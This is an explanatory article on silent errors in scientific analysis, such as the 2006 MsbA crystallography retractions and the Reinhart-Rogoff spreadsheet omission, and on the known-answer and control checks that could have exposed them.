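# Silent analysis errors in published science, and the known-answer checks that would have caught them

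## What makes an analysis error silent, and what a known-answer check is

A *silent error* is a mistake in an analysis that yields a plausible result with no crash, warning or failed diagnostic. The mistake may be in a program, a spreadsheet formula, a label or a piece of equipment. Well-known examples are the swapped data columns that led to a set of crystallography retractions in 2006, the countries missing from an average in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's spreadsheet on public debt and growth, and the loose cable that made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light. Specialists had examined each result before its release and had not found the mistake.

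An *AI agent*, a language model that writes and runs code and acts on the results over many steps, can fail in the same way when it analyses data. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every row of the first with every row of the second and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows. The code didn't crash, because this is a legitimate operation that people sometimes want.

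A *known-answer check* runs an analysis on an input whose correct output the analyst already knows, then compares the actual output with the correct one. Cryptography has an established version called the "known-answer test". Mozilla's *VE 09*, a copy of the US test requirements for encryption modules, requires each module to run its algorithms on a known case at power-up. The test fails if the output differs from the known answer.

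In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain that oracles are hard to obtain because nobody knows the right answers in advance for most real programs, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. The problem is extreme in research, because people run studies to find out what they don't know. A known-answer check avoids this problem by replacing the real data with a case small enough to work out on paper, simulated data with a planted effect, or a specimen that someone has already measured by other means.

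### A reversed subtraction

Suppose four patients each give one reading on a drug (*a*) and one on a placebo (*b*), and a higher reading is better. The pairs are (7, 5), (4, 5), (9, 6) and (6, 4). The program should report *a* minus *b*, which gives +2, −1, +3 and +2, an average of +1.5. But the programmer has typed *b* minus *a*, so the average is −1.5, and a drug that helped appears to have done harm.

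Most of the numbers people use to judge such an analysis stay the same. The average absolute difference is 2 in both versions. The standard deviation is also unchanged, and so is the two-sided p-value, because only the sign of the test statistic changes. The average absolute difference is therefore a *blind diagnostic* here, meaning a quality measure whose value is the same whether or not a given error is present. A diagnostic that is blind to one error may still detect another. If the programmer had typed *a* plus *b*, the average absolute difference would have risen from 2 to 11.5.

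One made-up pair settles the matter. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 3 the answer must be +7, and the faulty program returns −7. Other checks, all of them sensible, do less well:

| Check | Correct program | Reversed program | Fault exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference in the real data | 2 | 2 | No |
| Four pairs in, four differences out | 4 | 4 | No |
| Exchange the inputs 10 and 3: the sign must flip | +7, then −7 | −7, then +7 | No |
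| Equal inputs, 5 and 5: the answer must be 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Inputs 10 and 3: the answer must be +7 | +7 | −7 | Yes |
| Compare the average with that of a second, correct program | +1.5 and +1.5 | −1.5 and +1.5 | Yes |

The pair (10, 3) is a *positive control*, a known-answer check in which a known effect must appear, and (5, 5) is a *negative control*, in which an effect must not appear. Both terms come from the laboratory, where usage is loose. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, found "negative control" applied to untreated groups, to groups on standard care, and to separate populations that should show no response. In one of their examples, which is close to the sense used here, researchers screening compounds for the ability to stop biofilm, the protective layer around a colony of bacteria, put a proven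 antibiotic in some wells of the plate and nothing in others. The antibiotic must suppress the film completely, and the untreated wells must show no suppression. If either control fails, the readings for the new compounds are of little use.

The same pair of controls works on records as well as on plates. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a study of health risks in people who caught the virus after vaccination, used a result from earlier research as its positive control: unvaccinated people have a higher risk of fatigue after infection. For a negative control, the researchers compared 605,453 people who had received a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with 571,291 who had received it on even-numbered days, and expected similar risks. Negative controls of this kind mainly detect bias in who ends up in which group. They can also expose a coding mistake, but only one that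 creates a false difference. If the program had reversed every comparison, the odd-and-even test would have looked just as reassuring, as (5, 5) does in the table. The positive control would have exposed the reversal only if the researchers had specified that the risk must go *up*.

Counting rows and swapping the inputs are *consistency checks*, which test whether parts of an analysis agree with each other, without reference to an outside answer. They take little effort and are very effective against some errors. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents (2026)* describes a task with three files of hourly geomagnetic readings that had no header row. The software read the first row of data as column names, and the merge that followed inflated the table 260-fold without raising an error. A rule that flags any step that increases the number of rows more than fivefold caught the problem on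 a sample of 100 rows. The same rule would miss a reversed subtraction, which doesn't change the number of rows.

The last line of the table is an *independent reanalysis*, which repeats the analysis from the same data with separately written code or separate equipment. It is especially useful in research because it needs no known answer. However, a disagreement shows only that at least one of the two versions is wrong, and both can be wrong even when they agree. For example, if someone had swapped the column headings in the data file, two independently written programs would both give the incorrect answer of −1.5.

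### Four conditions for "would have caught"

After a silent error is discovered, people tend to name a check that would have caught it. This claim is counterfactual, and four conditions must hold before readers should believe it.

The first is *availability*, meaning that the reference and its answer existed at the time. A made-up pair of numbers, such as 10 and 3, always meets this condition. For a reference specimen or an earlier measurement, the dates have to be checked, and a standard published two years after the paper does not count. *Testing Scientific Software (2018)*, a review of how scientists test their programs, notes that perfect oracles are often unavailable for scientific code, so the reference is frequently a partial one that covers a simple case but not the complicated case the study is about.

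The reference must also pass through the same code, settings and equipment as the real data (*same path*). In the example of the swapped column headings, a programmer who types in 10 and 3 directly, bypassing the file, gets +7. The check passes, but the published result is still backwards. Only a patient with a known response, entered into the file with the others, would reveal the swap.

LIGO, the American pair of gravitational-wave observatories, uses a real subtraction of this kind: each detector measures the length of one arm minus the length of the other. A wrong sign at one site would invert the signal there and spoil the estimates of where the source lies. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of planting a known signal. A software injection adds numbers to data that the detector has already recorded. A hardware injection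 physically pushes a mirror, so that the false signal travels through the instrument, its control systems and the analysis. Software injections take little effort, and the team runs them in large numbers, but they enter after the point where a calibration mistake would arise. The team therefore checked the sign with hardware injections, simulating signals from 15 spinning neutron stars, of which 14 were strong enough to recover. A wrong sign would have appeared as a mismatch in phase between the two sites. It would not have changed the recovered amplitude, just as it would not have changed the average absolute difference above. The sign turned out to be correct.

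Epidemiologists have much the same requirement. According to *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series*, a control comparison is useful only if the biases in the main study are likely to affect the control too.

*Sensitivity* means that the error would have moved the check's output beyond the tolerance. Sometimes one can calculate this. If the true difference in the test pair is *d*, the reversed program returns −*d*, which is off by 2|*d*|. With a tolerance of *t*, the check fails the program only when 2|*d*| > *t*. The reversed program therefore passes a test with readings of 5.2 and 5.0 and a tolerance of 0.5, because its answer is off by only 0.4. With the pair (5, 5), *d* is zero, so the reversed program passes at any tolerance. Where calculation is impossible, one can plant the error in a correct program and see whether the check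 fails. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design (2026)* reports seeding 45 defects into correct factory simulations to find out which ones the checks would flag. This practice seems less common than it should be. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that researchers most often judge an oracle by its resemblance to a known one, and less often by whether it catches injected faults.

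The remaining condition is *independence*, which means that the expected answer did not come from the faulty step. A common programming habit breaks this condition. A programmer runs the code on 10 and 3, sees −7, and stores −7 as the expected output for future tests. Later tests will then pass with the bug still in place. Mughal and Bilal note that expected outputs taken from the current code catch later changes but not a bug that is already present. They also rank second opinions by how independent they are. An independently developed reference program ranks highest, a comparison among existing programs ranks lower, and agreement among several programs written by the same language model ranks lowest, since those programs can all share a misunderstanding.

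### Hubble's mirror, and checks that nobody believed

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape, an error ten times the specified tolerance. A telescope is not a published finding, but this case is especially useful for studying checks because the test equipment survived almost untouched, so investigators could measure what it was able to detect. NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to the reflective null corrector, a device in which a lens sat 1.3 mm out of place. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, used this device both to guide the polishing and to verify the finished mirror. The final test was therefore not independent. The technicians had polished the mirror until it matched the device, and the test could only confirm the match. Rodney, in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and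 Lessons Learned*, a NASA report on quality assurance, notes that the final data looked "perfect".

Perkin-Elmer had run better checks. One was a known-answer check in the strict sense. The staff placed an optical unit that mimicked the reflection from a perfect mirror under the null corrector to align it, and the resulting pattern showed the error. A second null corrector, built only from lenses, also showed the error when the staff used it to measure the finished mirror's curvature. The staff blamed both readings on faults in the checking devices, which they regarded as "uncertified" and less precise than the main null corrector. The devices were less precise, but the investigators calculated that they were accurate to 0.14 and 0.02 of a wavelength, and the error in the mirror's wavefront was about 0.4. Neither device could certify the mirror to the 0.01 that Perkin-Elmer was aiming for,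 but either could reveal an error of 0.4. The staff had compared the accuracy of their checks with the specification instead of with the size of the error.

People ignored large discrepancies between the devices, although Rodney reports that a firm of optical consultants held that cross-checking would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore". Meeting the four conditions establishes that a check would have given the wrong output. Whether the error would then have been corrected depends on someone believing the output and having the authority to act on it. The readings deeply worried some of Perkin-Elmer's technical staff, but NASA found no sign that their concerns were formally reported outside the division.

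A check can also fail because the reference is wrong. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly planted a false signal in their detectors to test their colleagues. The analysts found it, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. When the organisers revealed the details of the planted signal in March 2011, its true position in the sky was far from the one the analysts had derived. LIGO's own account attributes this to a sign error at one detector, in the software that had planted the signal. The error did not affect detection, and the analysis recovered the right position once the team allowed for it. A failed known-answer check shows that the output and the expected answer disagree, but it takes further work to learn which is wrong. The LIGO team did that work within hours, whereas Perkin-Elmer's staff assumed they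 already knew.

### Hindsight, and what a case can show

It is too easy to claim that a check would have caught an error when you already know what the error was. The test with 10 and 3 looks obvious to a reader who has been told about the sign. The programmer had not been told, and might as reasonably have worried about missing readings, duplicate patients or mixed units, each of which would call for a different test and another afternoon's work. Someone who knows the error can always find a check that works. The investigators of the Hubble mirror admit that their own judgments "clearly benefit from hindsight". They also distinguish between the unit that mimicked a perfect mirror, which *did* detect the error, and a later focus test, which only "might have" revealed it because the telescope's sag under its own weight muddied the data.

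A partial remedy is to count only checks that a team could have adopted as routine without knowing what was wrong. Trying one case with a known sign qualifies, since it guards against a whole family of mistakes. It also helps to define the sources of bias and its expected direction before running the control, as *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, recommends.

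Case reports, however carefully reconstructed, also can't establish how often a mechanism occurs. They can only show how it worked in a particular case, such as where a column went, which diagnostics stayed normal, and which input would have given the wrong answer. *When Errors Become Narratives (2026)*, a study of silent failures in a single AI agent system over eight weeks, acknowledges that its own collection holds only failures that had stopped being silent. Those still hidden when the study ended are missing, so the longest times to discovery are unknown. Published science has the same gap, and it also lacks records of errors that known-answer checks exposed early, because these are fixed quickly and never become cases. The known cases are therefore a poor guide both to how common silent errors are and to how often checks succeed. Rates have to come from audits that choose their papers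 by a fixed rule, before anyone knows which of them are wrong.

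## The swapped columns behind the 2006 crystallography retractions

In December 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego, withdrew five years of work on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE, which sit in the cell membrane and move molecules across it. The notice, *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006), appeared in *Science*. Proteins of this kind matter in medicine because some of them pump antibiotics out of bacteria or chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. According to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), a news report in the same issue, a home-made data-analysis program had flipped two columns of data.

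The retractions covered five papers, three in *Science* and one each in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) lists them with five matching entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. A blog post, *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), incorrectly counts six, including one in *Nature*.

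### How heavy atoms reveal a protein's hand

Amino acids, the units of a protein, come in two mirror-image forms, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from the L form. As a result, the helices in a protein coil to the right, like an ordinary screw. If the helices in a map of a protein coil to the left, the map is a mirror image of the actual structure.

To make such a map, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal containing a vast number of copies of the protein. The crystal scatters the beam into thousands of *reflections*, and a detector records the intensity, *I*, of each one. Each reflection is a wave whose amplitude, *F*, is roughly the square root of *I*. The detector can't record the wave's phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it arrives. Crystallographers need the phases to calculate the map, so recovering them is the central problem of the method.

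Reflections come in pairs, (+) and (−), which correspond roughly to X-rays striking the front and the back of the crystal. If the crystal holds only light atoms, both members of a pair are equally strong, and a protein would give the same data as its mirror image. At suitable wavelengths, heavy atoms such as mercury or selenium scatter X-rays with a slight delay, which strengthens one member of the pair and weakens the other. The difference between the two amplitudes, F(+) − F(−), is called the *anomalous difference*.

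Wang, Wlodawer and Dauter (2007), in *What happens when the signs of anomalous differences or the handedness of substructure are inverted?*, give the relation that makes this gap useful:

F(+) − F(−) ≈ 2*f* sin(φ − α)

Here φ is the unknown phase of the reflection, α is the phase of the heavy atoms' own contribution, and *f* is the strength of their delayed scattering. If the difference is positive, the sine is too, so φ lies within 90° of α + 90°, which serves as a first estimate. If the difference is negative, the estimate is α − 90°, so reversing the sign shifts the estimate by half a cycle.

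To find α, crystallographers first have to locate the heavy atoms. The programs that locate them use the size of the anomalous difference and ignore its sign, so the arrangement they return fits the data no better than its mirror image does. Crystallographers usually calculate a map from each and keep the arrangement whose map looks like a protein.

### What the program did

Chang's program converted *I* to *F*. Suppose a pair of reflections has I(+) = 100 and I(−) = 81. The amplitudes should be F(+) = 10 and F(−) = 9, a difference of +1. The program swapped the labels, giving F(+) = 9 and F(−) = 10, a difference of −1. In both cases, the average amplitude is 9.5 and the size of the difference is 1. In *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter*, the notice for one of the EmrE papers, Ma and Chang (2007) attribute the error to an in-house program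 that was not part of any conventional package.

Chang told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that ten lines of code were responsible and that he had considered the program's output as trustworthy as a social security number. "I didn't question it then," he said. Outsiders had little chance to question it either, because the 2001 paper on MsbA named only standard software for data processing. Dima, a contributor to a crystallographers' mailing list, pointed this out after the retraction, in a message that also quoted *Science* as reporting that Chang had inherited the program from another laboratory.

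### Why the swap alone does not invert a structure

Chang's group said the sign change had given their structures the wrong hand. In 2007, the crystallographer Brian Matthews objected that exchanging F(+) and F(−) does not generally produce an inverted structure. He was right about the swap alone, but Wang and colleagues worked out the effect of combining it with a second inversion, which explains how the group got a readable map.

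Take a reflection with α = 30° and a positive anomalous difference, so that the correct estimate of its phase is 120°. Reversing the difference turns +90° into −90°. Using the mirror image of the heavy atoms turns 30° into −30°. There are four combinations:

| Anomalous differences | Heavy-atom arrangement | Estimated phase | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 120° | The protein |
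| Correct | Inverted | 60° | Mirror image of the protein, with density negative |
| Reversed | Correct | −60° | The protein, with density negative |
| Reversed | Inverted | −120° | Mirror image of the protein, with density positive |

The map is a sum of cosine waves, one for each pair of reflections. Shifting every phase by 180° turns the map's peaks into troughs, as in the third row. Changing the sign of every phase moves whatever was at position *r* to −*r*, which turns a protein into its mirror image, as in the last row. The second row combines both effects.

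Crystallographers clean up their first maps by *solvent flattening*, which smooths the watery regions between the molecules. It also removes negative features, so a map in which the protein is a trough is unusable. An analyst with reversed data who tries both heavy-atom arrangements will therefore find that one gives noise and the other gives a protein. Sound data give the same result, so nothing seems wrong. Trying both arrangements is a sensible safeguard against choosing the wrong one, but here it leads the analyst to the one that hides the swap.

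Wang and colleagues also describe an exception. When the arrangement of heavy atoms is identical to its own mirror image, as with the two zinc atoms in one form of insulin crystal, the swap alone inverts the positive part of the map. In the EmrE work, though, both inversions seem to have been present. Chang's group recalculated those maps in 2007 with the proper sign and an appropriate heavy-atom arrangement, and got the correct hand.

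Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, quotes the group's admission that its MsbA structures had the wrong *topology* as well as the wrong hand. Topology here means the order in which the protein chain links one helix to the next. The group attributed this error to low resolution and to breaks in the map where the connecting loops should have been. Jeffrey thinks the wrong hand made the topology error hard to avoid, because the group was fitting right-handed helices into a left-handed map. He inverted the published model of MsbA from the bacterium *E. coli* and laid it over the corrected one. Many of the helices were in corresponding places, but the chains did not overlay, so reflecting the published structures would not have been enough to correct them.

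### Jeffrey's planted error

Jeffrey introduced the swap into two sound data sets to find out how far an analyst could get without noticing it. He wrote a program that reversed the sign of every anomalous difference and changed nothing else. He then ran both versions of the data through the same steps of SHELX, a suite of crystallography programs that locates the heavy atoms, estimates the phases and flattens the solvent.

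One data set had a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (Å) and came from a domain of the protein MC159. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a lower figure means finer detail. The other data set came from S2P, an enzyme embedded in the cell membrane, and had a resolution of 3.8 Å, closer to the quality of the MsbA and EmrE data. Both proteins carried selenium as the heavy atom.

SHELX rates a map partly by its *contrast*, which is high when the protein stands out from the flat solvent, and partly by a *pseudo-free correlation*, which measures agreement with data held back from part of the calculation. The tables in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* show that these figures barely changed. For MC159, the better heavy-atom arrangement gave a contrast of 0.49 with both versions of the data, and correlations of 73.5% and 73.6%. For S2P, the contrast was 0.76 with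 both versions, and the correlations were 64.8% and 64.3%. The statistics from the heavy-atom search differed by a few points at most, which nobody would notice without comparing the two versions.

These diagnostics are very good at exposing one inversion but cannot detect two together. When the heavy-atom arrangement did not match the data, the contrast for MC159 fell from 0.49 to 0.32 and the correlation dropped by at least 15 points.

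Cross-checks within the analysis passed too. When Jeffrey used the phases from the reversed data to look for the heavy atoms, positive peaks appeared exactly at their positions in the inverted arrangement. He saw the same result with a different software suite, SOLVE/RESOLVE. He also used an inverted copy of the S2P structure as the starting model for solving S2P again, and the scores were essentially as good as usual. He reports these last two results without figures, but they agree with the algebra of Wang and colleagues, which does not depend on the software.

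The error was visible only in the electron density map, and only when the resolution was high enough. The model that fitted the MC159 map from the reversed data was made of D amino acids, the mirror-image form, which Jeffrey considers hard to miss at high resolution. The S2P map, at 3.8 Å, was less clear, but the hand of the helices and many side chains were still plainly visible. When he used the same S2P phases to calculate a map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the 2001 MsbA paper, the hand became very difficult to detect, because at that resolution a helix looks much like a plain cylinder, which has no hand.

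But low resolution can't be the whole explanation. The *E. coli* structure was at 4.5 Å and a second MsbA, from *Salmonella*, was at 4.2 Å, but the third MsbA and the two EmrE structures were at 3.7 or 3.8 Å, a resolution at which the hand of S2P was clear. The comparison is imperfect, because Chang's group had soaked osmium, mercury or arsenic compounds into their crystals, and their maps may have been poorer than the S2P map. Jeffrey suggests that the group interpreted each later map to fit the topology they already believed in. That can't explain the first EmrE structure, because EmrE is unrelated to MsbA. He finds it hard to understand how the error survived five papers in four years.

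### Which checks would have exposed the swap

Five checks were within the group's reach in 2001. Against the four conditions they do as follows:

| Check | Available | Same path | Sensitive | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known crystal through the same program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone examines the hand | Yes |
| Same file through a standard package | Yes | Yes, from the intensities onward | Yes, if the comparison keeps the signs | Yes |
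| Hand of the helices in the MsbA map | Yes | Yes | Hardly, at 4.5 Å | Yes |
| Alignment with the related protein HisP | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Free R factor | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, then weakened | Partly |

The positive control would have been a well-diffracting crystal of known structure, such as egg-white lysozyme, a standard laboratory protein, carrying a heavy atom. The group would have had to process its intensities with the home-made program, because a file converted elsewhere would have bypassed the fault. Jeffrey's MC159 experiment shows that such a test can detect the fault, and the expected answer comes from chemistry and other people's work. The group could have run this test routinely, without suspecting a sign error.

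An analyst who solved lysozyme in the usual way, by trying both hands and comparing scores, might still have missed the error, because the statistics would have been excellent. The analyst also has to check which way the helices turn. Two other checks would work: keeping the heavy atoms at their known positions, in which case reversed data give only a negative map, or calculating from the known structure which sign each anomalous difference should have. Jeffrey did not have access to the source code of Chang's program, so his experiment establishes only what reversed data do. The claim that the program would have failed the test relies on the group's own description of it.

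Converting the same intensity file with a standard package would have been quicker. Jeffrey says that well-tested software such as CCP4, a widely used suite that had existed for years, would have made the mistake less likely. If the group had compared the two outputs, they would have seen that every anomalous difference had the opposite sign. This check needs no map, so it works as well at 4.5 Å as at 1.8 Å. It fails if the analyst compares only average amplitudes or the sizes of the differences, which are the same in both outputs. It also misses mistakes made before the conversion. Jeffrey mentions that a wrong description of the detector's geometry could also reverse the hand, although this is unlikely. Both converters would then give the wrong sign, but measuring a known crystal on the same equipment would expose the error.

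Every natural protein also provides a known answer to check against, because its helices must be right-handed. The MsbA map was therefore a positive control that required no extra work and went through every step of the analysis. At least for the first paper, however, this control was not sensitive enough to reveal the error.

The comparison with HisP did not reliably distinguish the correct MsbA structures from the wrong ones. HisP is a bacterial protein with a part resembling the section of MsbA that breaks down ATP, the cell's fuel, and its structure had been known since 1998. Jeffrey superimposed the two and measured the typical distance between matching atoms. For *E. coli* MsbA, the correct structure matched HisP to 1.5 Å over 90 atoms and the wrong one to 1.6 Å over only 44. For *Salmonella* MsbA, the correct structure matched to 1.5 Å over 176 atoms and the wrong one to 1.3 Å over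 195, so the wrong structure did better. A group that expects a certain shape can build it into an unclear map, and Jeffrey adds that the result may be biased because the resemblance between the proteins was known before anyone built the models.

### How the free R factor fell

Crystallographers had a general-purpose warning sign, the *free R factor*. The ordinary R factor is the percentage mismatch between the measured amplitudes and those calculated from the finished model. A modeller can lower it by fitting noise, so crystallographers keep a small test set of reflections out of the fitting. The free R factor is the mismatch on that set.

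The error showed in the free R factor, which was 45% for the first version of the *E. coli* model. That was the top of the range Jeffrey found among structures in the Protein Data Bank with resolutions between 4.0 and 4.5 Å, which ran from 22% to 45% with a mean of 33%. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal. To represent the disorder they used *multicopy refinement*, which fits many overlapping copies of the protein at once. With 16 copies the model had 16 times as many adjustable quantities for the same data, and the free R factor fell to 38%. Perkin-Elmer's staff had similarly found an innocent explanation for their alarming readings of Hubble's mirror.

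Two other choices weakened the measure further. The group picked the test reflections at random, but their crystals contained several near-identical copies of the protein in each repeating unit, eight for *E. coli* MsbA. This symmetry links reflections in the test set to reflections used in the fitting, so the test set was not independent. The group also discarded weak reflections for at least three of the five structures. Jeffrey found that applying the same cutoff to the corrected MsbA structures removed up to 32% of the reflections and lowered the R factors by up to 4 points.

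The tables in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* allow a comparison between the wrong multicopy models and the corrected models of the same proteins. The figure in brackets is the gap between the free and the ordinary R factor, which tends to widen when a model fits noise:

| Protein | Wrong model: free R (gap) | Corrected model: free R (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 38% (11) | 31% (3) |
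| MsbA, *Salmonella* | 33% (5) | 36% (2) |
| EmrE with a bound substrate | 35% (7) | 36% (3) |
| EmrE without substrate | 35% (3) | 36% (2) |

In three of the four pairs, the wrong model has the better free R factor, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because resolutions and cutoffs differ. The gap between the free and working R factors is a better guide. It is larger for the wrong model in every pair, though by only one point in the last. Jeffrey concluded that the group concentrated on getting the free R factor into the "publishable range" and paid too little attention to how well the model fitted the map.

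Readers could not make that comparison themselves. Some of the Protein Data Bank entries contained only one atom for each amino acid, as did the corrected structures. Terwilliger, a crystallographer at Los Alamos, wrote to the mailing list that if the group had deposited the anomalous data, others could have discovered the problem and possibly corrected it. But if the group had deposited amplitudes from the home-made program, these would already have had the wrong sign, and an outsider would have obtained the same inverted map. To find the cause, an outsider would have needed the intensities from before the conversion.

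### The conflicting evidence, and Sav1866

Petsko has little faith in technical checks of this kind. He thinks the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it fits what is already known about the molecule. The MsbA structures were "notably inconsistent" with the biochemistry of ABC transporters, the large family of ATP-driven pumps that includes MsbA, and he can't understand why the referees at *Science* weren't worried. Christopher Higgins, a specialist in these proteins, told Gawrylewski that when his group saw the structure, they "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why".

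Both men were speaking after the retraction. Before it, the conflict had several possible explanations. One group argued in 2003 that a single MsbA molecule fitted the biochemistry well enough, and that the odd way two molecules joined was an artefact of crystallisation. In the same year Stephan, in *A Tale of Two Transporters*, reported puzzlement over the disagreement among the first ABC transporter structures. Kaspar Locher, who had determined the structure of another member of the family, called the MsbA structure a surprise but "an impressive tour de force". His protein imports vitamin B12 and MsbA exports a lipid, so a difference in shape did not prove a mistake.

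EmrE is a harder case for Petsko's rule. An electron microscopy structure already existed in 2003, before either of Chang's EmrE papers. It was coarse, at 7.5 Å, but it came from different equipment and a different method. Korkhov and Tate (2009), in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, report that both of Chang's structures were completely different from it, but that the corrected structure with a bound substrate fitted it extremely well. The corrected paper, *X-ray structure of EmrE supports dual topology model* (2007), also calls the two highly similar. So the group had a strong warning available in 2004. Tate had worked on the microscopy and was not a neutral judge, but Chang's group, whose structures had conflicted with his, came to agree.

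The same comparison would have misled people in other respects. The corrected structure of EmrE *without* a substrate still doesn't match the microscopy, because the protein in that crystal was not in its natural shape. A mismatch can therefore arise without a software error. EmrE works as a pair of molecules, and five biochemistry papers had concluded that the two point the same way. Chang's wrong structures had them pointing in opposite directions, as did the microscopy and the corrected structure. Korkhov and Tate suspect that the protein studied in those five papers was misfolded. A referee who rejected Chang's structures for contradicting those papers would have rejected them for a feature that later work upheld.

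The error came to light after Roger Dawson and Locher published a higher-resolution structure of Sav1866, a bacterial exporter related to MsbA, in September 2006. According to Petsko, it was completely consistent with the biochemical evidence on the family, and *Structures of ABC transporters*, a later review, credits it with casting serious doubt on the MsbA structure. It was only an indirect check on Chang's program. It came five years after the first paper, and none of its data had passed through his code, so it could show that something was wrong with the MsbA structure but not what. Once Chang had read the Sav1866 paper, though, he quickly traced the fault to the conversion step. Locher had finished his structure even though Chang seemed to have beaten him to it, and Petsko argues that journals should value such second reports as highly as the first.

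In the meantime, other laboratories had relied on the structures. Gawrylewski reports 729 citations to the five papers combined. Petsko writes that for five years researchers interpreted their own measurements in terms of the wrong structures, and that a number of them could not publish results that seemed to contradict those structures. He knew of at least one investigator who was denied a grant because his biochemical data disagreed with them. Nobody seems to have counted such cases.

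## The missing countries in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper on the relationship between government debt and economic growth. It covered 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. Their growth averaged roughly 3% to 4% a year when government debt was below 90% of gross domestic product (GDP), and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Part of that drop came from a spreadsheet formula that stopped five rows too early.

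Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found the fault in April 2013 and wrote it up with two of his teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. Their paper, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), reports that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on the economic effects of high public debt in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper had appeared in a conference issue of the *American Economic Review*, and *Reinhart Rogoff ten years later replication* (2020), which reran the analysis in the statistical language R, notes that it had no formal peer review.

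### A formula that stopped at row 44

Reinhart and Rogoff sorted each year of each country's record into one of four debt categories: below 30% of GDP, 30% to 60%, 60% to 90%, and above 90%. They averaged each country's growth within each category, then averaged those country figures to get one number per category. A summary sheet held the country figures, with one row per country and one column per category.

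The postwar figures filled rows 30 to 49, but the formulas covered only rows 30 to 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The formulas for a second block of figures, going back to 1790, had the same fault and covered rows 5 to 19 instead of 5 to 24.

The result looked normal because an average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers it covers. Leaving out a few ordinary countries therefore still gives a plausible average. The software gave no warning because it had no information about how many countries the authors meant to include.

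Empty cells made the fault even harder to see. A country with no years in a debt category has a blank cell in that column, and the average skips it. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately excluded the only years in which Australia and Canada had debt that high. Belgium was therefore the only one of the five countries missed by the formula that had a number in the above-90% column, so the formula averaged seven countries instead of eight.

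Herndon and colleagues list the seven figures: Greece 2.9, Ireland 2.4, Italy 1.0, Japan 0.7, New Zealand −7.9, the United Kingdom 2.4 and the United States −2.0. They add up to −0.5, which gives an average of −0.07, or −0.1 after rounding. Adding Belgium's 2.6 raises the total to 2.1 and the average across eight countries to about 0.3.

Reinhart and Rogoff reported means, medians and individual country averages. In their second statement on the affair, reproduced in INET's *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*, they call these "standard robustness checks". But the means and medians used the same short range, in all four categories and in both periods. A median reduces the influence of extreme values but does not correct for missing rows, so comparing the overall mean with the overall median could not reveal the error.

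The paper's bar chart showed average growth of about 3.4% in the 60% to 90% category, but an appendix table in the working-paper version gave 2.8%. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch and taken it as a warning, though it did not show that rows were missing. Herndon and colleagues could reproduce only the chart's figure.

### How much each cause contributed

Herndon and colleagues criticized three other parts of the calculation. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They had given each country equal weight, regardless of how many years it spent in a category. Someone had also copied New Zealand's figure into the summary sheet as −7.9 instead of −7.6.

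The critics then recalculated average growth above 90% with different combinations of these causes:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, each year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
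| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| Those two and the formula error | 0.0% |
| All of these and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The formula error lowers the result by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on what else is in the calculation. Most of the fall comes from excluding some years while also weighting countries equally. Either choice alone lowers the result by 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 1.9.

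New Zealand shows how the effect of the missing years depended on the weighting. It had five years of debt above 90%, with growth of 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in 1946 to 1949 and −7.6% in 1951. If every year counts equally, the 1951 slump hardly matters because it is one year among about a hundred. If every country counts equally and all five years are included, New Zealand contributes an average of +2.6%. But if every country counts equally and the first four years are missing, 1951 alone represents New Zealand and counts for an eighth of the result, or a seventh if Belgium is missing too. One country's data later had a similarly decisive effect on an estimate of the economic damage from climate change.

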